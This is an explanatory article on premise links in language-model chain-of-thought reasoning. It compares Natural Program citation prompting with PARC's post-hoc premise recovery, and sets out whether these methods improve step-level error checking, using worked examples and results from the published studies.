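# Premise links in chain-of-thought reasoning: how they are imposed or recovered, and whether they help checking

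## What are premise links, and why would a checker want them?

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer. They write it as a sequence of sentences, but the logic rarely runs straight from each sentence to the next. The ninth sentence may depend on the second and the sixth but not the eighth. A premise link is an explicit connection from an earlier statement to a later one that relies on it. Researchers add these links mainly to help with checking. A checker (a person, a program or, most often, another language model) can use them to judge each sentence against the few statements that support it.

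A model's written working is now called a chain of thought, after the prompting method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The prompt included a handful of examples, each with a question, some intermediate steps and an answer, and large enough models copied the pattern. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Wei and colleagues saw an advantage in letting a reader see where a chain went wrong, though they left open how well the text reflects the computation behind the answer.

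Later models needed no examples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the model o1, describes training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. This training taught o1 to correct its mistakes and drop failing approaches. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training method in more detail. The reward for a first version, R1-Zero, depended on the final answer and some formatting, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the responses grew longer and began to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches.

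A *trace* is the full text a model writes while working towards an answer. A short trace is also called a *chain*. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long trace, with plans, checks and abandoned attempts, before it answers.

### Right answers and right derivations

A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as it gives to sound reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning and reports that models trained with it still often write invalid proofs.

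It is easy to find small cases where a wrong step still leads to the right answer. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) includes one in which GPT-3.5 calculates how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on two even numbers in a row. The correct working is 1/2 − 1/4, but the model wrote 1/3 − 1/12, which also equals 25%. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a set of synthetic reasoning problems, a model got 26047 where the correct value was 25913. The next operation took the smaller of −69 and a large multiple of that number, so the result was −69 with either value.

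How often faulty reasoning leads to a right answer depends on what counts as faulty. Wei and colleagues read 50 right-answer chains from LaMDA, an older model, and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of those. One of the two questions was about a resonance frequency that falls when a violin is muted. The model correctly said that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude falls. In the other 22 solutions, eight errors were in an exploratory branch or were repaired by the model, seven were in side claims, and seven were slips that did not change the answer. On engineering problems,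 an arithmetic check in *EngTrace* (2025) flagged slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the right answers from the five best models. The rate depended on how much arithmetic each model showed.

So a right answer from a strong model is fair evidence that the main line of argument holds, and weaker evidence that every step is true. The physics sample is small and its labels are debatable. When physicists and a separate debate between two language models each identified a first false step, it was the same step only about half the time. Checking the derivation matters more when there is no answer key, as with a proof or an open problem. It also matters when the answer is plainly wrong and someone has to find the step that caused the error.

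### Steps, premises and the graph

Take a shopping problem. The question supplies four statements and asks for Ana's change:

- (1) Pens cost 3 dollars each.
- (2) Notebooks cost 5 dollars each.
- (3) Ana buys 4 pens and 2 notebooks.
- (4) She pays with 50 dollars.

A model answers in four steps:

- (5) The pens cost 12 dollars (from 1 and 3).
- (6) The notebooks cost 10 dollars (from 2 and 3).
- (7) The total is 22 dollars (from 5 and 6).
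- (8) The change is 28 dollars (from 4 and 7).

A *step* is one unit of a trace that a checker judges as a whole. Depending on the method, it can range from part of a sentence to a paragraph. A *premise* of a step is an earlier statement, from the question or a previous step, on which the step directly relies. Step 8 relies directly on the total but only indirectly on the price of a pen, which the total depends on, so the price is not a premise of step 8.

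A *premise link* runs from a premise to the step that relies on it, and the steps and their links make up the *step graph*. Ana's graph, which also includes the question's statements as nodes, has eight links. Statements 1 and 3 point to step 5, and statements 2 and 3 point to step 6. Steps 5 and 6 both point to step 7. Step 7 and statement 4 point to step 8. Since links only run from earlier to later, the graph has no cycles. Steps 5 and 6 are next to each other on the page, but no link runs between them, so the model could have written them in either order.

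*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions on the premises of a step. A checker must be able to verify the step from them alone, and removing any one of them must make that impossible. The *minimal premise set* is the smallest set of earlier statements from which a checker can verify the step. For step 8, it consists of statements 4 and 7. The two conditions alone don't fully identify this set, because a checker can also get 28 from the payment and the two subtotals (50 − 12 − 10), and needs all three. Statements 1 to 4 would also work, but the checker would have to solve the problem again.

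The definition also lets steps rely on some unstated background knowledge. In an example from Ling and colleagues, someone eats 4 apples a day in November, and a step can use the fact that November has 30 days without listing it. With this allowance, premise sets tend to be small. In the mathematics solutions studied by Mukherjee and colleagues, a chain averages 7.30 steps and 11.27 premises, or about one and a half premises per step.

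Explicit structures of this kind are older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 trees that derive answers to grade-school science questions from simple facts. Annotators built the trees by hand, taking about 20 minutes per question, and the average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. The paper also trained language models to write such trees in a compact notation, in which Ana's first step would read "sent1 & sent3 -> int1: the pens cost 12 dollars". The models were given the conclusion and picked their starting facts from supplied sentences. When the input held only the right sentences, 35.3% of the trees matched the reference perfectly. This fell to 25.6% with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and to 2.9% when the models had a whole corpus to search. The automatic scoring was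 harsh, since one set of facts often allows several valid trees. A model writing a free-form chain gets no list of candidate facts, usually has no conclusion to aim at, and leaves some premises unsaid. One statement can also serve several steps, as statement 3 does for Ana, and a tree can show this only by repeating the statement.

### Local and propagated errors

Suppose the model writes in step 5 that the pens cost 15 dollars. Step 7 then becomes 15 + 10 = 25, and step 8 becomes 50 − 25 = 25. Three of the four steps now state something false about Ana's shopping, although the model made only one mistake.

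Step 5 is a *local error*, a mistake in the step itself, such as a wrong sum or an invalid inference. Steps 7 and 8 are *propagated errors*, which Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors. Each follows correctly from its premises, but at least one of those premises is wrong. Step 6 comes after the mistake but is fine, because no path in the graph leads to it from step 5. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, earlier work dealt with propagated errors only by discarding everything after the first mistake, which here would include step 6.

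The distinction matters for repair, since steps 7 and 8 need only new numbers once step 5 is corrected. Propagated errors are also common, at least in the data of Mukherjee and colleagues, which contain 764 local errors and 741 propagated ones. Those proportions may not be typical, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions and GPT-4o planted some of the errors.

Two errors can also cancel. If step 8 had read 50 − 25 = 28, the answer would be right, but the chain would contain two local errors. The error in step 8 would count as local despite the step's bad premise, because the subtraction itself is wrong.

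### Three ways to check the chain

In *whole-chain checking*, the checker judges the complete trace in one call. In *prefix checking*, it judges each step in a separate call that also includes everything before that step. In *premise-only checking*, it also judges each step in a separate call, but the call includes only the step and its premises. In both step-by-step methods, the chain passes only if every step does. The table below compares the three methods on Ana's chain. Its last column counts a statement each time it appears in a call.

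| Method | Calls | In view when the checker judges step 8 | Statements read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain | 1 | 1 to 8, all judged together | 8 |
| Prefix | 4 | 1 to 7, and step 8 | 26 |
| Premise-only | 4 | 4 and 7, and step 8 | 12 |

On the faulty chain, a competent premise-only checker rejects step 5, because 4 pens at 3 dollars each do not cost 15 dollars. It accepts step 7, because 15 plus 10 is 25. The links then show that step 7 depends on a rejected step, so step 7 is a propagated error.

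At step 7, a prefix checker has enough context to detect that the 15 is wrong, so its instructions must specify how to handle that error. Yeadon and colleagues tell it to assume that earlier steps have already passed a check and to report only a new error. Mukherjee and colleagues, who use prefix checking as their baseline, include "accumulation error" among the labels the checker can choose.

People who favour premise-only checking hope, first, that a checker will make fewer mistakes when it sees less irrelevant text. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to grade-school mathematics problems and found that models did much worse. Ling and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 whole chains to check, half of them sound and half flawed. On most datasets it scored about 50%, no better than chance, because it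 called nearly all of them correct. Ling and colleagues conjectured that irrelevant premises caused this.

This evidence is still some way from a demonstration. Shi and colleagues measured how well models solve problems, not how well they check steps, and both experiments used models that are now several generations old. A bias towards approval would also produce the scores that Ling and colleagues saw, and shortening the text might not remove that bias. Shi and colleagues also found that telling the model to ignore irrelevant information reduced the damage, so cutting the text may not be the only remedy.

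Leaving text out also carries the risk that it was relevant. Suppose the question had mentioned a 2-dollar coupon and the model had overlooked it. Every step would still follow from its cited premises, but the answer would be wrong, and no premise-only call would contain the coupon.

Premise links could also reduce how much the checker has to read. For a question with m statements and a chain with n steps, prefix checking reads nm + n(n + 1)/2 statements in total, which grows with the square of the chain's length. Premise-only checking reads n(p + 1), where p is the average number of premises per step. With Ana's four given statements and two premises per step, a chain of 100 steps would require reading 5,450 statements for prefix checking and 300 for premise-only checking. Whole-chain checking would require only 104, so premise-only checking saves reading only compared with prefix checking.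 These counts exclude the instructions sent with every call, the checker's replies, and the work of finding the links.

An ordinary chain doesn't include premise links. Ling and colleagues prompt the model to cite its premises as it writes, in a format they call Natural Program. Mukherjee and colleagues instead recover the links from a finished chain and call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

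## How can a model be prompted to cite the premises of each step?

Natural Program, the format that Ling and colleagues introduced, needs no extra training. The prompt tells the model to write down the question's statements as a numbered list, then answer step by step, referring back to that list. The steps continue the list's numbering, and each opens with its own number and, in brackets, the numbers of the earlier statements it uses. The prompt also includes a solved arithmetic problem and ends by asking the model to follow the same template. Ling and colleagues wrote separate templates for multiple-choice questions, dates and a letter puzzle.

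Ana's shopping problem would look like this in Natural Program:

- #1. Pens cost 3 dollars each.
- #2. Notebooks cost 5 dollars each.
- #3. Ana buys 4 pens and 2 notebooks.
- #4. She pays with 50 dollars.
- #5. How much change does she get?
- #6. (by #1 #3) Step 1: Calculate the cost of the pens. 4 × 3 = 12
- #7. (by #2 #3) Step 2: Calculate the cost of the notebooks. 2 × 5 = 10
- #8. (by #6 #7) Step 3: Calculate the total cost. 12 + 10 = 22
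- #9. (by #4 #8) Step 4: Calculate the change. 50 − 22 = 28
- #10. (by #5 #9) Final Step: The original question is #5. Ana gets 28 dollars in change.

The question now has a number, so each step's number is one higher than before. The model tags the last entry "Final Step", cites the original question there and states the answer. The template also has the model declare in this entry that it hasn't missed any information, but the method doesn't verify this. It checks only the steps, not the numbered list, which the model compiles itself. If the model leaves a coupon out of the list, later calls can't recover it.

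The order within a step also matters, because the model writes the citation before the working and so has to commit to its premises before it uses them.

### What the checker receives

Because the citations follow a fixed pattern, a short script can look up the cited statements and build a separate call for each step. For #8, the total, the call would contain:

- Information: "Calculate the cost of the pens. 4 × 3 = 12" and "Calculate the cost of the notebooks. 2 × 5 = 10"
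- Reasoning: "Calculate the total cost. 12 + 10 = 22"
- Instruction: double-check the reasoning, analyse whether it is correct, and end with "yes" or "no"

The checker's input at #8 omits the prices, the 50 dollars and the question, but includes the working inside each cited step. If #6 contained an error such as 4 × 3 = 15, that error would still be in the input, and the checker might reject #8 even though its own reasoning is correct.

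GPT-3.5 both wrote the chains and checked them. The checking prompt has its own worked example, which shows the checker applying three tests to a step. The checker looks for the source of every number, checks whether the logic achieves the step's purpose, and redoes the calculations. A step that fails any of these tests gets a "no", and the step in the example fails all three. Ling and colleagues count an unclear verdict, such as "not applicable", as a "yes".

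### Only fully verified chains vote

Sampling several chains and taking the most common answer was already a standard way to get better answers. Ling and colleagues add a filter and call the result unanimity-plurality voting. The model writes 10 chains for a question. The checker judges every step three times, and a step passes if most of the judgments accept it. The system keeps a chain only if all its steps pass (unanimity), and returns the most common answer among the chains it keeps (plurality). If it keeps none, it can answer "unknown". Ana's problem would take 150 checking calls.

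A poster by Ling and colleagues has an example where the filter changes the result. Avery is having 12 people to dinner, and each needs a dinner plate, a salad plate and a bowl, which cost 15 dollars together. The right total is 180 dollars. Two of the poster's three chains treat the three pieces as three place settings, calculate 12 × 3 = 36 settings and arrive at 540 dollars, so a plain vote would choose 540. But both chains cite only the statement about the 12 guests for this step, and the 3 comes from a different statement. A grounding test can reject both chains for the missing citation, which leaves the chain that answers 180.

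### What worked on GPT-3.5

The main experiment used six datasets: AddSub and GSM8K (school word problems), AQuA and MATH (harder mathematics), a set of date questions, and the letter puzzle, Last Letters. For each dataset, Ling and colleagues took 100 human-labelled chains, half of them sound and half flawed, so guessing would score 50%.

Whole-chain checking scored 52%. It accepted 97% of the sound chains but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones. Premise-only checking with Natural Program scored 69%, accepting 85% of the sound chains and rejecting 54% of the flawed ones. It did best on GSM8K, where it accepted 84% of the sound chains and rejected 84% of the flawed ones.

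It would be a mistake to credit the whole 17 points to the premise links. The whole-chain checker judged ordinary chains, while the premise-only checker judged different chains in a different format. It also judged them one step at a time, with a prompt that spelled out the three tests. A second experiment kept the Natural Program format and the separate calls, and varied only what each call contained:

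| In each call | Sound chains accepted | Flawed chains rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier statements, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Cited premises only, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| Cited premises only, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Cutting the text down to the cited premises added 12 points, and including the worked example added 16. The table has no row with all earlier statements and no example, so it doesn't show whether either change alone would have helped.

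The restriction mainly reduced false alarms. It raised the acceptance of sound chains by 19 points and the rejection of flawed ones by only 6. This is slightly surprising, because Ling and colleagues had conjectured that irrelevant premises made GPT-3.5 approve nearly everything. Step-by-step checking had already removed most of that bias. It rejected 48% of the flawed chains even with all the earlier statements in view, compared with 7% for whole-chain checking.

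The worked example had nearly the opposite effect. Excluding Last Letters, where the results are odd, it raised the rejection rate for flawed chains from 21% to 64% and lowered the acceptance rate for sound ones from 88% to 82%. This makes sense, since the example shows a step failing every test.

The checker's ability also limited the results. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, scored 57% with the same method, and 66% after Ling and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 steps that GPT-3.5 had judged. All these models are long out of date, so the scores don't predict how well a current model would check, but they still help show which parts of the method mattered.

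### Misses and false alarms

In Last Letters, the model joins the final letters of a series of words, so "Apple Is" gives "es". The premise-only checker accepted 96% of the sound chains but rejected only 6% of the flawed ones. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so no statements can be left out. The scores were almost identical when the checker saw every statement, which is consistent with this explanation.

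The paper's template for the task suggests another explanation. Each step carries forward the letters joined so far, so the last step cites only that string and the instruction to join letters. The problem may come more from the checking prompt, whose worked example is about tracing numbers and redoing sums, which a letter puzzle doesn't involve. Without the example, the checker accepted only 12% of the sound chains and rejected 80% of the flawed ones. Its verdicts on this task seem to have depended more on the prompt than on the chains.

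The checker can also miss errors that come from misreading the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. The intended answer is 63, but GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. Every number in that step has a source, and the arithmetic is correct given that a quarter is worth 25 cents. The step cites only #1, so the checker isn't given the question. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find such errors.

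Requiring citations also makes a new kind of error possible, in which the reasoning is right but the citations are wrong. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly wrote 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the statement about April. The checker found no source for the 0.81 and rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the step doesn't follow from its cited premises, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know how much it rained.

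The checker also made plain mistakes. In a problem about painting a house, a step used a figure of 240 hours that appeared nowhere in its premises. The checker flagged this but passed the step anyway, wrongly concluding that 240 could be calculated from a number that did have a source. In a problem about doughnuts, a premise contained the line 10 × 12 = 120, but the checker rejected the next step because it found no source for 120.

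### Why better chains gave slightly worse answers

The following table gives Ling and colleagues' figures for the accuracy of GPT-3.5's final answers, with 10 chains per question in every column.

| Dataset | Ordinary chains | Natural Program, all chains vote | Natural Program, only verified chains vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.62% | 87.05% | 86.01% |
| AQuA | 70.18% | 70.34% | 69.49% |
| MATH | 35.93% | 36.75% | 36.48% |
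| AddSub | 92.36% | 93.67% | 93.54% |
| Date | 69.97% | 72.49% | 71.45% |
| Last Letters | 81.60% | 92.98% | 92.60% |

The format alone did not noticeably lower accuracy, and it raised accuracy a lot on Last Letters, the task where checking failed. The filter then lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by at most about one point.

Ling and colleagues looked for the cause of the accuracy loss on GSM8K. In 91.6% of the problems, the right answer and the most popular wrong one were more than two votes apart, so filtering was unlikely to change the result. In the remaining 8.4%, chains with the right answer made up 49.4% of the candidates. The filter removed 46.2% of these chains but only 40.6% of those with a wrong answer, which lowered the right answer's share of the vote to about 47%.

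Ling and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 76.3% of the right-answer chains that the filter removed, and sound reasoning in 78.0% of those it kept. Together, those figures imply that the filter raised the share of right-answer chains with sound reasoning from about 53% to 78%. This helps a reader who wants a derivation to rely on, but it doesn't improve a vote on the final answer, which counts right-answer chains equally whether or not their reasoning is sound.

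### When every step must pass

Requiring every step to pass is a harsh rule for long chains. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound chain of n steps then passes with probability 0.98^n, which is 90% for 5 steps and 67% for 20. For 450 steps, which a reasoning model's trace can reach, it is about 0.01%. To pass 90% of sound chains of that length, the checker could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 4,300.

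GPT-3.5 was far from this. It accepted 85% of the sound chains in the main experiment. If those chains averaged five steps, it wrongly rejected about 3% of sound steps and would have accepted only about half of sound 20-step chains.

False alarms also make a checker look better on flawed chains than it is. If a chain of 20 steps has one real error and the checker misses it, a false-alarm rate of 2% per step still gives a 32% chance that the checker rejects the chain because of one of the other 19 steps. A score for whole chains counts that rejection as correct, even though the checker flagged the wrong step.

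Taking several votes per step helps much less than it would if the votes were independent, because the same model reading the same text tends to repeat its mistakes. With independent votes, a majority of three would cut a 2% false-alarm rate to about 0.12%, and a sound chain of 450 steps would pass 59% of the time. On AddSub, GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of the sound chains with one vote per step, 90% with three and 92% with ten. Three independent votes should have raised acceptance to about 98%. Rejection of flawed chains hardly changed, from 38% with one vote to 40% with ten.

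If false alarms cluster in a few awkward chains, the other chains pass at a higher rate than 0.98^n. But clustering seems unlikely to make a rule workable when it fails by a factor of thousands.

### Do newer models answer worse when they have to cite?

In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) tested a similar format on more recent models. Each step gives a justification, then a list of parent steps, then a conclusion, so the model explains the inference before it names the premises. GPT-4.1 answered the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition, 32 times each. It scored 26.5% in this format, averaging 17.8 steps per solution, and 25.7% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, averaging 40.3.

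The difference in accuracy is too small to mean anything. The citation prompt also had the advantage of four solved examples, while the ordinary prompt had none. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those examples with ones written by a model from another company, the score dropped to 22.7%, a bigger change than the format had made. The result does support the claim that GPT-4.1 could cite its premises without answering noticeably worse.

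The models often broke the format's rule that every step except the last must serve as a premise for some later step. Of GPT-4.1's answers, 26.5% were right, but only 16.8% were right with no step left unused. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 52.4% and 17.0%. Zhang and colleagues call a right answer with no unused steps "perfect reasoning", which is too generous, because the measure covers only the links and the final answer. A false step passes as long as a later step cites it. The measure also counts every unused step as a fault, though it may be only a harmless side remark.

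Researchers have also started to train models to cite premises. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on logic puzzles. For each step, the model gives an identifier, a list of at most four dependencies, a logical rule and a conclusion in formal notation. A formal prover checks the steps. The full reward of 1 is given only if the answer is right and every step verifies, while a right answer with an unverified step receives 0.3. *LogicTrack* (2026) instead uses its response format to require each step to state the premises and earlier verified conclusions it uses.

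Chen and colleagues compared this model with one they had trained on the final answer and basic formatting alone. On the hard test puzzles, the citing model got 93.0% of the answers right and the other model 91.3%. But a language-model judge found both the answer and the derivation correct in 76.1% of the citing model's outputs and only 22.0% of the other's. On a more difficult set of puzzles, the figures were 56.1% and 11.9%. The models differed in both format and reward, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the citations. The citations do give the prover something to check, and without that a reward for each step would be much harder to compute.

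Stricter formats can greatly reduce accuracy, however. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write a graph instead of prose. In the arithmetic tasks, each node is either a number or an operation that lists its inputs, and a program runs the graph to get the answer. On iGSM, a set of generated word problems, the graph models averaged 59%, compared with 49% for models trained on ordinary chains. But on MATH they scored 19%, compared with 61% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason freely.

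Senatorov and colleagues found signs that the models had seen much of MATH during their original training, which would help a model that can answer from memory in free text. I-O graphs of this kind may also be a poor fit for the algebra and geometry in MATH. The graph models' success on another test, GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators, can be explained by the program doing the unfamiliar arithmetic for them, while the other models have to do it in words. None of this is strong evidence against Natural Program, which doesn't restrict what the model writes after the citation.

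A looser template has helped with code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked AI agents whether two changes to a program would give the same test results. The agents could read the code but not run it. The template required numbered premises about what each change does, a claim about each test's result supported by tracing the code, and a conclusion drawn from those claims. On 170 difficult pairs of changes, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%.

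In one pair, both changes shortened a year to two digits. Without the template, an agent assumed that "format" was Python's built-in function. With the template, it looked the function up and found that the project had its own "format", which would fail when given a number. The benefit seems to have come from looking things up. Opus took an average of 28 actions with the template and 10 without it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the extra searching. For a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Ugare and Chandra report a gain of 7 points on another set of code changes, almost none on questions about code (84.2% to 84.8%), and a small loss in locating bugs.

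A more basic obstacle with reasoning models is that a prompt has little influence on how they write their traces. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with a formatting instruction such as a word limit or a required language. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the visible answer and 15.6% of the time when it applied to the trace. No instruction required citations. The closest was to write the trace in JSON, a structured data format, which no model ever did.

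*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) got much the same result with a simpler test, which instructed models to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." Only two models did this more than half the time, and some put the sentence at the start of the visible answer instead.

Training can raise compliance a little. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces that followed instructions, and its compliance rose from 11% to 27%. They couldn't test closed models, because the developers withhold the traces, and newer models may comply more often. For the open models of 2025, at least, a prompt to cite premises would mostly have affected the final write-up, and the reasoning trace would have had no premise links unless someone added them afterwards.

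## How well can premises be recovered from an ordinary chain?

PARC, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, starts from a finished chain with no citations and has a language model work out the links. It works on any chain divided into separate steps, whereas Natural Program needs the chain to be written in its format. But PARC relies on one model to interpret another model's text, and it can get the links wrong.

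The paper's two conditions still apply. A checker must be able to verify a step from its premises alone (verifiability) and must need every one of them (minimality). *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but requires only one of a step's minimal premise sets, which allows for steps that have several, such as Ana's change.

PARC doesn't test either condition. Its prompt defines a premise as an earlier step that the next step directly relies on, and states that the premises should make the next step fully verifiable. Whether the resulting set is minimal depends on which steps the model selects.

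PARC also treats the whole question, along with any general mathematical principles, as a single premise, step 0. In Ana's shopping problem, this merges the four given statements. Steps 5 and 6 (the pens and the notebooks) then rely only on step 0, step 7 (the total) relies on steps 5 and 6, and step 8 (the change) relies on steps 0 and 7. This is cruder than citing single statements, but PARC always includes the full question when it checks a step's logic, so the input to that check would at least include an overlooked coupon.

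### One query per step, or one per pair

In *aggregative mapping*, the model gets the question, the steps so far and the next step, and lists all the premises of that next step with a reason for each. This takes one query per step. In *dyadic mapping*, the model considers one pair of steps at a time and decides whether the earlier one is a premise of the later one. This takes one query per pair, and a chain of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, not counting pairs that include the question. Ana's chain would need 4 aggregative queries or 6 dyadic ones, and a chain of 100 steps would need 100 or 4,950.

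With either method, the model can miss a premise or add an unnecessary one. If it misses the link from the total to the change, the checker receives the question and the claim that Ana gets 28 dollars, but not the 22-dollar total that connects them. It then has to solve the problem again or reject the step as unsupported. The missing link also hides propagated errors, because an error in the total can't be traced to the change.

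If the model finds that link but also adds one from the pens to the change, the checker reads one unnecessary line and will probably reach the same verdict. This is why Mukherjee and colleagues care more about *recall*, the share of the true links that the model finds, than about *precision*, the share of its links that are true.

But an extra link can do harm. If the model mistakenly lists the pens step as a premise of the notebooks step, and the pens step is wrong, PARC will label the notebooks step a propagated error even though it is correct. The argument for recall is based only on whether the checker can verify a step, and leaves out the use of links to label propagated errors.

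### The PERL dataset

Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL to test both the links and the error checks. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of training problems, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chains, and the researchers sampled about 50 with a right answer and 50 with a wrong one for each source. GPT-4o then planted errors in the right-answer chains and adjusted the later steps to match. The resulting dataset has 607 chains, of which 203 have a right answer, 214 have a wrong one and 190 have a planted error.

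The reference labels come from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which marked the premises of each step and any errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand. They found discrepancies in the premises of 4, usually extra premises, and in the error labels of 5, with no clear pattern.

Those rates are about 6% and 7%, but with only 71 samples, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. A PERL score therefore measures agreement with o1-preview. A model gets credit for adding the same unnecessary premises as o1-preview and loses recall for leaving them out.

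The chains are also nearly linear. They average 7.30 steps, and their longest dependency path averages 6.02, so most steps probably rely on the one just before. A rule that always cites the question and the previous step might do quite well. The published comparison does not include this baseline, so it is hard to know how much skill a high score requires.

### How many links do models find?

This table gives the results for aggregative mapping on the two best-known sources.

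| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67% | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% | 51% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 98% | 70% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 94% | 69% | 90% |

The larger models found nearly all the labelled links, but on MATH about three in ten of the links they produced were extra, meaning they were not in the labels. Llama 3.1 8B also found most of the labelled links, but half of the links it produced on MATH were extra. The paper's summary reports 90% recall for open models, which is true of the larger ones but not of Qwen 2.5 7B.

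A model with high recall for single links still misses at least one link in many chains. An average chain has 11.27 premises. If a model has a 97% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all of them in about 71% of chains. At 90%, this falls to about 30%.

Dyadic mapping took more compute and mostly did worse. On GSM8K chains with a right answer, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% but lowered its precision from 89% to 75%. On chains with a wrong answer, precision fell from 85% to 68% and recall fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini did especially badly on chains with planted errors, where its precision fell from 72% to 55% and its recall from 87% to 54%.

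Mukherjee and colleagues found that the dyadic method often led the model to accept indirect dependencies. Ana's change does depend on the cost of the pens, so a model asked only about that pair can easily answer yes. With the aggregative method, the model chooses among all the earlier steps at once and can leave out the cost of the pens because the total already includes it. Minimality is a property of the whole set of premises, so it is awkward to test one pair at a time.

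### Three stages of error checking

Once it has the links, PARC checks for errors in three stages:

- **Arithmetic and algebra:** A language model sees the step alone and looks only for wrong calculations.
- **Logic:** The model sees the step, its premises and the question. It decides whether the step follows, and has instructions to assume that the premises are correct.
- **Propagation:** A program walks the graph. If a step passed the first two stages but has a faulty premise, the program labels it a propagated error.

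In the version of Ana's chain where the pens cost 15 dollars, the first stage can catch the error if step 5 is written as "4 × 3 = 15". If the step is only "the pens cost 15 dollars", there is no calculation to check, so the second stage has to catch the error by comparing the step with the question. The program then marks steps 7 and 8 as propagated errors.

The baseline is prefix checking, in which the model chooses among "correct", "mathematical error", "logical inconsistency" and "accumulation error". Mukherjee and colleagues merge the two kinds of local error, mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies, for scoring because models often confuse them.

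PARC did better in most of the comparisons. Averaged over the right, wrong and corrupted chains, GPT-4o's accuracy in labelling steps rose from 69% to 80% on GSM8K and from 67% to 76% on MATH. Qwen 2.5 72B gained the most of any model on GSM8K, rising from 63% to 81%.

### Where the gain comes from

For GSM8K chains with a wrong answer, the paper reports the share of steps of each error type that received the right label.

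| Model and method | Correct steps | Local errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prefix checking | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, PARC | 94% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prefix checking | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | 89% | 75% | 58% |

The largest change by far is in propagated errors, which PARC labels with a program, not a language model, by following links from steps that have already failed. Weighting the three columns equally comes close to reproducing the paper's overall scores for these chains. With that weighting, propagated errors account for about six-sevenths of GPT-4o's net gain and a slightly higher share of Llama 3.1 70B's.

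Most of the headline improvement, at least on these chains, comes from bookkeeping. That helps with repair, but it isn't evidence that a checker judges better when it sees less text. A prefix checker could find the local errors and then pass its verdicts to the same program. Without testing that setup, we can't tell how much of the gain requires premise-only checking.

The baseline's instructions also make propagated errors hard to label. They list "using wrong intermediate results" under accumulation errors, but also class the use of a wrong value for a variable as a logical inconsistency. A prefix checker could reasonably give 15 + 10 = 25 either label, but "logical inconsistency" gets no credit even though it identifies the problem.

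The gain on local errors, 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama 3.1 70B, is better evidence of improved judgement. But here too, the methods differ in more than the amount of text. PARC gives the model two separate chances to find a local error, each with a narrower task. The instructions also differ. In the baseline, the model is told to "mark a statement as CORRECT unless you find a specific error", while under PARC's logic prompt it must decide whether the step follows directly from its premises. A model may accept more steps under the baseline instruction, regardless of what other text it sees.

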